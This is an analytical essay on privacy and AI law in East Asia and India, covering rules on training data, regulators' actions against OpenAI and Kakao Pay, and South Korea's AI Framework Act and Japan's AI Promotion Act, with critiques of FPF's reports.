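Companies that use chatbots have duties too. In a notice of 2 June 2023, Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) warned businesses that they might break the law if they entered personal data without the person's consent and the provider used it for anything beyond answering the prompt. A hotel, for example, should check that the provider will not train on a guest's complaint before pasting it into a chatbot.

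A company may also want to train a model on data it already holds, such as years of customer emails. Whether it can do so depends partly on why it collected the data. In China, the company would probably need new consent if it had not mentioned AI training when it collected the emails. Australia allows a related use that the customer would reasonably expect. Singapore has an exception for improving products or developing new ones, if the company needs the data in identifiable form and a reasonable person would consider the use appropriate.

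### Correction, erasure and data minimisation

A developer with a legal basis still has duties to the people whose data it uses. All five countries give people a right to see and correct their personal data, and China, Japan and South Korea also give them a right to have it erased.

These rights suit a database, in which a company can find a person's record and change it. A language model has no such record. During training, a developer adjusts billions of numerical values until the model predicts text well, and information about the dentist is spread across many of them. If the dentist asks for erasure, the firm can delete the profile from its dataset, but this does not alter a model it has already trained. The firm can retrain the model without the profile, which is expensive, or block answers about the dentist, which leaves the information in the model.

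The problem is worse when a model memorises part of its training data and repeats it. Paulger describes a Californian artist who found photographs from her private medical records in a dataset used to train several image generators. Removing the photographs from the dataset would not have removed any trace of them from those models.

Data minimisation means collecting only the personal data that a purpose requires. Chinese and South Korean laws state the principle explicitly, and the other three countries have rules with a similar effect. The firm needs ordinary prose to teach its model language, but not the dentist's phone number. It can remove most phone numbers automatically. Names are harder to filter because some, such as the prime minister's, must stay in the data for the model to be useful. Paulger is right that these principles apply to AI training, but in 2024 they did not make clear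 how much filtering was enough.

### The Japanese and South Korean actions against OpenAI

Data protection authorities in both countries took action against OpenAI in 2023. On 1 June the PPC issued a warning under Article 147 of Japan's privacy act. Its summary tells OpenAI not to obtain sensitive data without consent unless a legal exception applies, and sets out four steps for training data:

- Take measures to keep sensitive data out of the information it collects.
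- Reduce any sensitive data that remains as soon as possible after collection.
- Delete or de-identify any that it still finds, before turning the information into a training dataset.
- Follow requests from individuals or the PPC not to collect sensitive data from particular sites, unless it has a good reason to refuse.

The PPC also told OpenAI not to use sensitive data from users who had opted out of training. It asked the company to explain in Japanese, to users and non-users, why it used personal information. The warning carried no penalty. According to The Japan Times (2023), the PPC had not confirmed any specific violation.

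The four steps are a practical compromise. The PPC expected some sensitive data to get through and asked OpenAI to keep removing it, but did not demand that OpenAI stop crawling or obtain consent from everyone on the web.

South Korea's case began after a software bug showed some ChatGPT Plus subscribers the names, email addresses, billing addresses and partial card details of others for about nine hours on 20 and 21 March 2023. The Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak* reports that on 27 July the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) announced a fine of 3.6 million won, about US$2,700, because OpenAI had failed to report the leak within 24 hours. The PIPC found no negligence in OpenAI's security measures.

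The PIPC did find other faults with OpenAI, which published its privacy policy only in English, had no separate procedure for consent, and accepted users from the age of 13, although South Korean law requires a guardian's consent for children under 14. Paulger adds that the PIPC thought OpenAI was not open enough about the sources of its Korean training data. The PIPC gave the company until 15 September to comply.

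FPF's report dates this decision to March 2023 in the main text, which is when the investigation began, and correctly to 27 July in the appendix. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Personal Information Protection Commission ruling in an investigation into OpenAI* dates the announcement to 26 July. It and The Asia Business Daily both report that the leak affected 687 South Korean users, while FPF reports 689.

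A more important weakness of Paulger's summary is that it lists a lack of legal authority to train on personal data among the "common issues" in the Asian cases and an Italian decision. The published accounts of the Asian cases do not support this. Japan's authority warned OpenAI about sensitive data but found no violation, and South Korea's fined the company for a late report. The cases show that both authorities could hold a foreign developer to account, but they did not settle whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on web data.

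In January 2025 the PIPC went much further in a case about a customer-scoring model. It found that the payment company Kakao Pay had sent the data of 40 million users to Alipay, which used it to build the scores without notice or consent. The PIPC imposed fines of 8.3 billion won, roughly 2,300 times the OpenAI fine, and ordered the model destroyed, as IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* describes. Destroying a whole model avoids the problem of removing one person's data from it, but an authority would find destruction much harder to justify for a general chatbot with millions of users.

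### New guidance in South Korea and Singapore

In July 2024, two months after Paulger called for clearer guidance, South Korea's PIPC published a guide to training AI on public data. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Learning via SNS and Blogs, Is It Okay?*, a developer must have a legitimate purpose, show that it needs the data, and weigh its interests against those of the people concerned.

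On 6 August 2025 the PIPC issued broader guidelines. Shin & Kim's *PIPC Issues Guidelines on the Processing of Personal Information* (2025) reports that they cover every stage of a generative AI system's life. PPC Land's *South Korea establishes AI privacy framework with new guidelines* reports that they establish legitimate interests as the primary legal basis for training on public data. The PIPC still warned that indiscriminate scraping could infringe people's rights, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Guidelines for the Processing of Personal Information for Generative AI Development*.

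The firm in the example now has the guidance Paulger thought it lacked, at least for the dentist's profile. Using the post about depression still requires consent, because guidance cannot remove a statutory requirement. In 2025 the PIPC also sought a new legal basis for AI development. It would let companies reuse lawfully collected personal data without fresh consent if the PIPC approved the project.

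Singapore followed on 20 July 2026. The PDPC confirmed that developers can use the exception for public data when they crawl open websites, but it treats information behind paywalls or registration pages differently, according to CADE's *Singapore issues guidance on using personal data in generative AI systems*. In its June draft, the PDPC had also proposed that companies should not be able to rely on a general privacy notice to obtain consent for large-scale AI training. They would have to explain what data they use, what the model is for and how people can refuse, Digital Watch's *Singapore consults on personal data rules for generative AI* reports.

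The final guidelines place the main responsibility for compliance on the organisation that deploys a system. The PDPC also acknowledges that it is hard to find or correct one person's data in a trained model, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's PDPC issues new advisory guidance on use of personal data*. Paulger had raised the same problem two years earlier, and it still has no good technical solution.

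### Japan's new exemption for AI development

Japan has gone beyond issuing guidance and amended its privacy act. Parliament passed the amendments on 10 July 2026, and the government promulgated them a week later, according to A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated*. The amendments strengthen enforcement and apply to foreign companies that handle information about people in Japan when offering them goods or services.

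A new exemption in Japan will let businesses collect and share personal data without consent, but only for statistical analysis and AI development. Adnkronos' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026) reports that the exemption covers criminal records, race and medical history. Four opposition parties rejected the bill, arguing that the change could disadvantage the public.

For sensitive data, Japan's APPI amendment bill would cover only information that was already public, according to the International Bar Association's *Japan's 2025–2026 reforms of health data, AI and clinical research*. Companies would have to disclose what they were doing and agree in writing with any recipient that it would use the data only for statistical purposes. IAPP's *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses* stresses that the bill relaxes particular consent rules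 and does not create a general set of legal bases like Europe's.

The exemption's scope will depend largely on the meaning of its key term, "statistical processing". Training a language model extracts statistical patterns from text, but the finished chatbot may repeat a fact about a named person. If training qualifies, the firm could use the forum post about the neighbour, which the existing exception excludes. The government has yet to settle the details in regulations and guidelines, and the amendments should take effect by July 2028.

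### India

The 2024 report does not cover India, but FPF had followed the country's privacy legislation for years and appointed Malavika Raghavan as its senior fellow for India in 2021. The Indian government withdrew its draft data protection bill in August 2022, and that October Raghavan wrote about the bill's demise in an FPF post subtitled "The long road to nowhere".

India's Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act sooner than expected, in August 2023. The Act treats web data differently from all five countries in the report. It does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, or that someone else has published under a legal duty, and it has no separate category of sensitive data. So a developer could train on a woman's public post about her own depression without any legal basis under the Act, but would need one for a forum post about her neighbour.

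In November 2025 India's IT ministry published voluntary AI governance guidelines, which favour existing laws over a separate AI law for now. They list unresolved questions, including how far the exemption for public data applies to AI training.

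## The Korean and Japanese AI laws of 2025

Within about a year of FPF's 2024 report, South Korea and Japan had each passed a law specifically on AI. FPF analysed the two laws in long blog posts and warned at the end of each that it had worked from an English machine translation. This matters because some of FPF's conclusions depend on a law's exact wording.

### How South Korea merged its AI bills

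South Korea's 2021 AI bill had not passed by the April 2024 election. By November, members of the new National Assembly had introduced 20 AI bills, according to FPF's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* (2025). A subcommittee merged them into one bill, which the Assembly passed on 26 December 2024. The AI Framework Act, often called the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026.

The Assembly passed the AI bill during a political crisis. President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law on 3 December, and the Assembly had voted to impeach him on 14 December. Byoung-il Oh, president of the Korean digital rights group Jinbonet, writes for APC, an international network of such groups, that the parties nonetheless agreed on the bill after only two subcommittee meetings. In Oh's view, all the parties supported the AI industry, and no lawmaker fought for the people AI might harm.

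Much of the Act promotes the industry through government support for data centres, training data, technical standards and start-ups. Articles 31 to 36 set out the main duties for companies, and the heaviest apply to "high-impact" AI.

### The definition of high-impact AI

A system is high-impact if it may seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights and someone uses it in an area on the Act's list. FPF's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* gives the list in full:

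- energy supply and drinking water
- health care systems and medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric data in criminal investigations
- decisions with a major effect on a person's rights, such as hiring and lending
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public
- the assessment of pupils, from nursery to secondary school
- any other area that the government adds by decree

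Software that ranks job applicants would probably qualify. Software that recommends films would not, however many people use it.

FPF wrongly states in its introduction that providers of all systems outside this category "are not regulated". The Act also sets duties for generative AI and for systems trained with very large amounts of computing power, as FPF explains later.

### How the duties would apply to a medical AI firm

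Suppose an American firm with no office in South Korea sells hospitals there a program that looks for lung cancer in X-rays and drafts a report for the doctor.

Under Article 33, the firm must decide before launch whether its program is high-impact. It almost certainly is, because medical devices are on the list and a missed tumour could kill a patient. A firm that is unsure can ask the science ministry, MSIT. The ministry would normally answer within 30 days and could extend the deadline once by another 30, according to MSIT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which summarises the detailed rules under the Act.

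Article 31 requires the firm to tell users in advance that the product uses AI. Because the program also generates text, the firm must mark the reports as AI-generated. The Act is stricter about artificial sound, images and video that people could mistake for reality. Companies must label these so that users clearly recognise them as artificial, but can label artistic work in a way that does not spoil it.

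Article 34 contains the main duties for high-impact AI. The firm must have a risk management plan, measures to protect users, and people who supervise the system. It must also plan how to explain the system's results, as far as is technically possible, and keep records of what it has done. The draft decree added that the firm should publish the main points on its website, except for trade secrets, and keep the records for five years.

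These duties may add little work for a medical firm. Under the draft decree, a company meets them if it has already taken similar measures under another law, and MSIT gives the Digital Medical Products Act as an example. A firm that sells hiring software may have no such law to rely on.

Under Article 35, the firm "shall endeavor" to assess the program's impact on basic rights. It might check, for instance, whether the program misses more tumours in women than in men. FPF reads the assessment as voluntary but points to an incentive, which it considers fairly new. Public bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority to products that have had an assessment. This gives the firm a good reason to do one if it sells to public hospitals, but hardly any if all its customers are private.

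The safety duties in Article 32 probably would not apply to the firm. They cover systems trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, or single calculations. Reaching that threshold would take about 116 days on 10,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Companies whose systems reach it must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and report the results to MSIT.

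Article 36 requires some foreign companies without a South Korean office to appoint a local representative to deal with MSIT. According to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the requirement applies to companies with total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (US$662 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won (US$6.6 million), or a daily average of at least a million users in South Korea. A start-up with a few hospital customers would be well below all three thresholds.

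The maximum fine is 30 million won, about US$21,000. MSIT can impose it on a company that fails to tell users about AI, does not appoint a required representative, or disobeys an order. A company with no risk plan would therefore face a fine only if MSIT ordered it to write one and it refused.

### The Act's reach abroad

The Act covers conduct abroad that affects the South Korean market or users in the country. FPF suggests this may go further than the EU's AI Act, because a company could "indirectly impact" the South Korean market without selling an AI system there.

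The comparison leaves out that the EU's Act also covers some foreign companies that have not put a system on the European market, if people in the EU use its output. An American firm that used AI to analyse X-rays in the United States and sent the results to a clinic in Paris could fall under it. The word "indirectly" seems to be FPF's own, since its summary of Article 4 mentions only an impact on the market or users.

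The South Korean rule could still be broader in unusual cases. For example, a fund in New York that uses AI to trade South Korean shares may affect the market there even though nobody in South Korea uses the system's output. But the fund has no users to notify and offers no AI product, so it's hard to see which duty it could break, and the difference is probably small in practice.

### Two regulators

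FPF's warning about regulators is more convincing. The Act puts MSIT in charge of AI, but the privacy authority, the PIPC, was already regulating AI that uses personal data. In February 2025, for example, it announced a temporary halt to new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over privacy concerns. FPF finds nothing in the Act about the PIPC's role. The X-ray firm would answer to MSIT for its risk plan and to the PIPC for its use of patients' scans.

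For some products, the firm would also have to satisfy the medical device regulator. The rule about similar measures under other laws should prevent some duplication, but it does not help when regulators want different things. For example, MSIT might want the firm to keep detailed records so that it can explain a result, while the PIPC might want it to delete patients' data.

The government has begun to address the overlap. In November 2026, the National AI Strategy Committee decided that ministries should generally amend the Act and existing laws before proposing new ones (Kim, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*).

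### Too weak or too blunt?

Oh thinks the Act does far too little. It bans no uses of AI, its penalties are low, and it exempts AI for defence and national security. It also defines the people "affected" by AI without giving them any remedy. If the X-ray program missed a tumour, the patient would have to seek compensation under other laws.

After reading the September 2025 draft of the decree, Min came to a similar conclusion in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece for the privacy association IAPP. MSIT had added no areas to the high-impact list, planned to postpone fines, and chose a computing threshold ten times as high as the EU's. A company that used someone else's AI system would not have to take separate measures if the developer had met its duties. Min expected meaningful oversight to come only from privacy law. The size of the fines supports this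 view, since those in the PIPC's Kakao Pay case added up to about 277 times the maximum under the AI Framework Act.

ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, D.C., has almost the opposite complaint. Its *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) supports the Act's plans for strategy and industry but calls the regulatory mandates blunt. It argues that people can easily strip out labels, and that computing power is a poor guide to risk because small changes after training can make a model much more powerful. It also objects that paperwork shows whether a company followed a procedure, not whether its system works. ITIF would rather each ministry set measurable performance standards.

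ITIF is right about performance in the case of the X-ray program, because a hospital would learn more from the share of tumours the program misses than from a risk plan on the firm's website. But performance standards are hard to write, as Singapore found when it left the thresholds in AI Verify empty. ITIF's claim that Article 36 holds foreign firms to stricter rules is weaker. South Korean firms have the same safety duties, and MSIT can reach a company with an office in the country without a representative.

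These criticisms can all be partly true, since a small company that obeys the Act has to do all the paperwork, and the fine for ignoring it would barely affect a large company.

### South Korea's Act in practice

The president signed the enforcement decree on 21 January 2026, one day before the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. The computing threshold stayed at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but the International Trade Administration lists two further criteria, that the system uses state-of-the-art technology and that it could broadly affect basic rights. This partly addresses ITIF's objection, because computing power alone no longer determines whether a system qualifies.

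MSIT is also allowing a grace period of at least a year, during which it will generally not investigate or fine companies except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. Routine fines are therefore unlikely before late January 2027. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) recommends phasing in enforcement with higher penalties instead of extending the grace period.

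Parliament amended the Act in December 2025, before it took effect. Under the amended provisions, in force since 21 July 2026, public bodies are asked to consider AI products first, and groups at risk of being left behind by AI receive support, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). These changes mostly encourage the use of AI.

Many companies have so far had difficulty working out what the Act requires. Cho (2026) reports in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* that MSIT's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026, 212 of them about transparency and 117 about whether a system was high-impact. For example, MSIT's guidelines allow invisible watermarks, but companies that use one must also tell users at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. Companies complain that this leaves little reason to use the watermark.

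AI that a company uses only internally is another problem. In Kim's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026), the lawyer Kang Ji-won gives the example of a bank that builds its own AI to assess loan applications. The bank could argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI, and so need not tell applicants about the AI. Applicants who do not know that AI assessed them can hardly challenge the result. The Federation of Korean Industries, a business group, by contrast complained in October 2026 that in-house AI faced the same regulation as AI for customers, and asked for 19 changes to the rules, the Busan Ilbo (2026) reported.

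FPF had expected the decree to settle the criteria for high-impact AI, but they are still too unclear for companies to predict whether the Act covers them. Members of parliament are already trying to change the law. Ahn (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, counts nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. Another would exempt simple edits, such as colour correction, from labelling, and a third would add to the high-impact list AI that assigns work to employees.

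### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament approved the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. FPF's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* (2025) describes it as a "fundamental law", a type of Japanese law that sets principles and national policy but few detailed rules. The Act's main purpose is economic. Japan ranked only 12th in the world for private AI investment in Stanford University's 2024 index, and the government wanted to make it the "most AI-friendly country".

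Most of the Act is about what the government should do. It creates an AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of the prime minister and the rest of the cabinet, and requires it to prepare a Basic AI Plan. The government must also widen access to computing power and data, write guidelines that follow international standards, and study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights.

According to FPF, the only direct duty on businesses is to "endeavor to cooperate" with the government's measures. The Japanese text is firmer, since Article 7 directs businesses to strive to use AI but requires them to cooperate with government measures. The softer duty to strive to cooperate is in Article 8, which covers citizens. The difference matters little in practice because the Act has no penalties for companies that refuse.

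FPF expects the government to rely on companies' concern for their reputation instead. The government can investigate cases and give businesses guidance or advice, and FPF adds that it may be able to name offenders publicly. FPF took this last claim from Japanese press reports, which called the power likely, yet it presents "name and shame" as if it were an established part of the Act. Publicity could hurt a Japanese company that depends on its reputation at home, but it would probably worry a foreign developer with few Japanese customers much less.

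The Japanese Act would not require the X-ray firm to label, assess or file anything, but the firm would still have to comply with Japan's medical and privacy laws.

### Comparison with the EU and the regional trend

FPF places the Japanese and South Korean laws beside the EU's AI Act:

| | EU | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Protect health, safety and fundamental rights | Promote AI and limit its risks | Economic growth |
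| Risk categories | Four levels, plus rules for general-purpose models | High-impact AI, plus rules for generative AI and very large systems | None |
| Banned uses | Eight practices, such as social scoring | None | None |
| Duties for companies | Detailed, many of them before a product goes on sale | Notice, labelling and risk management | Cooperation with the government |
| Maximum fine | €35 million or 7% of global turnover | 30 million won | None |

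FPF thinks the three laws have similar ethical aims and differ mainly in how they pursue them. It says these differences might lead companies to move development to countries with lighter rules, or lead customers outside the EU to treat compliance with EU law as a sign of quality.

The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk AI uses such as hiring and credit scoring to December 2027, according to iNews24's *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026). South Korea's duties for hiring software therefore apply earlier than the EU's, though MSIT is not yet generally enforcing them with fines.

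FPF also suggests that South Korea and Japan are starting a regional trend towards "innovation-first" regulation. Two laws are weak evidence for this, especially since FPF describes South Korea's as a middle course between Japan's and the EU's. China, the region's largest AI market, has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023.

A light law may also do little for investment. Japan was already relying on voluntary guidelines when it ranked 12th in Stanford's index, so strict AI rules cannot explain its low position. FPF accepts that data, computing power, skilled people and the ease of doing business matter too.

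### The Basic AI Plan and an early test

FPF called the Act "arguably the beginning" because so much depended on the Basic AI Plan. Japan's cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025. The plan aims to speed up the use of AI, strengthen AI development in Japan, take a lead in international AI governance, and adapt work and society to the technology. It does not add penalties to the Act.

Japan's cooperative approach faced an early test in January 2026, after users of the social network X had used its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real people. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards. Under the AI Promotion Act, the government could investigate and give advice, but it could not have fined X for refusing.
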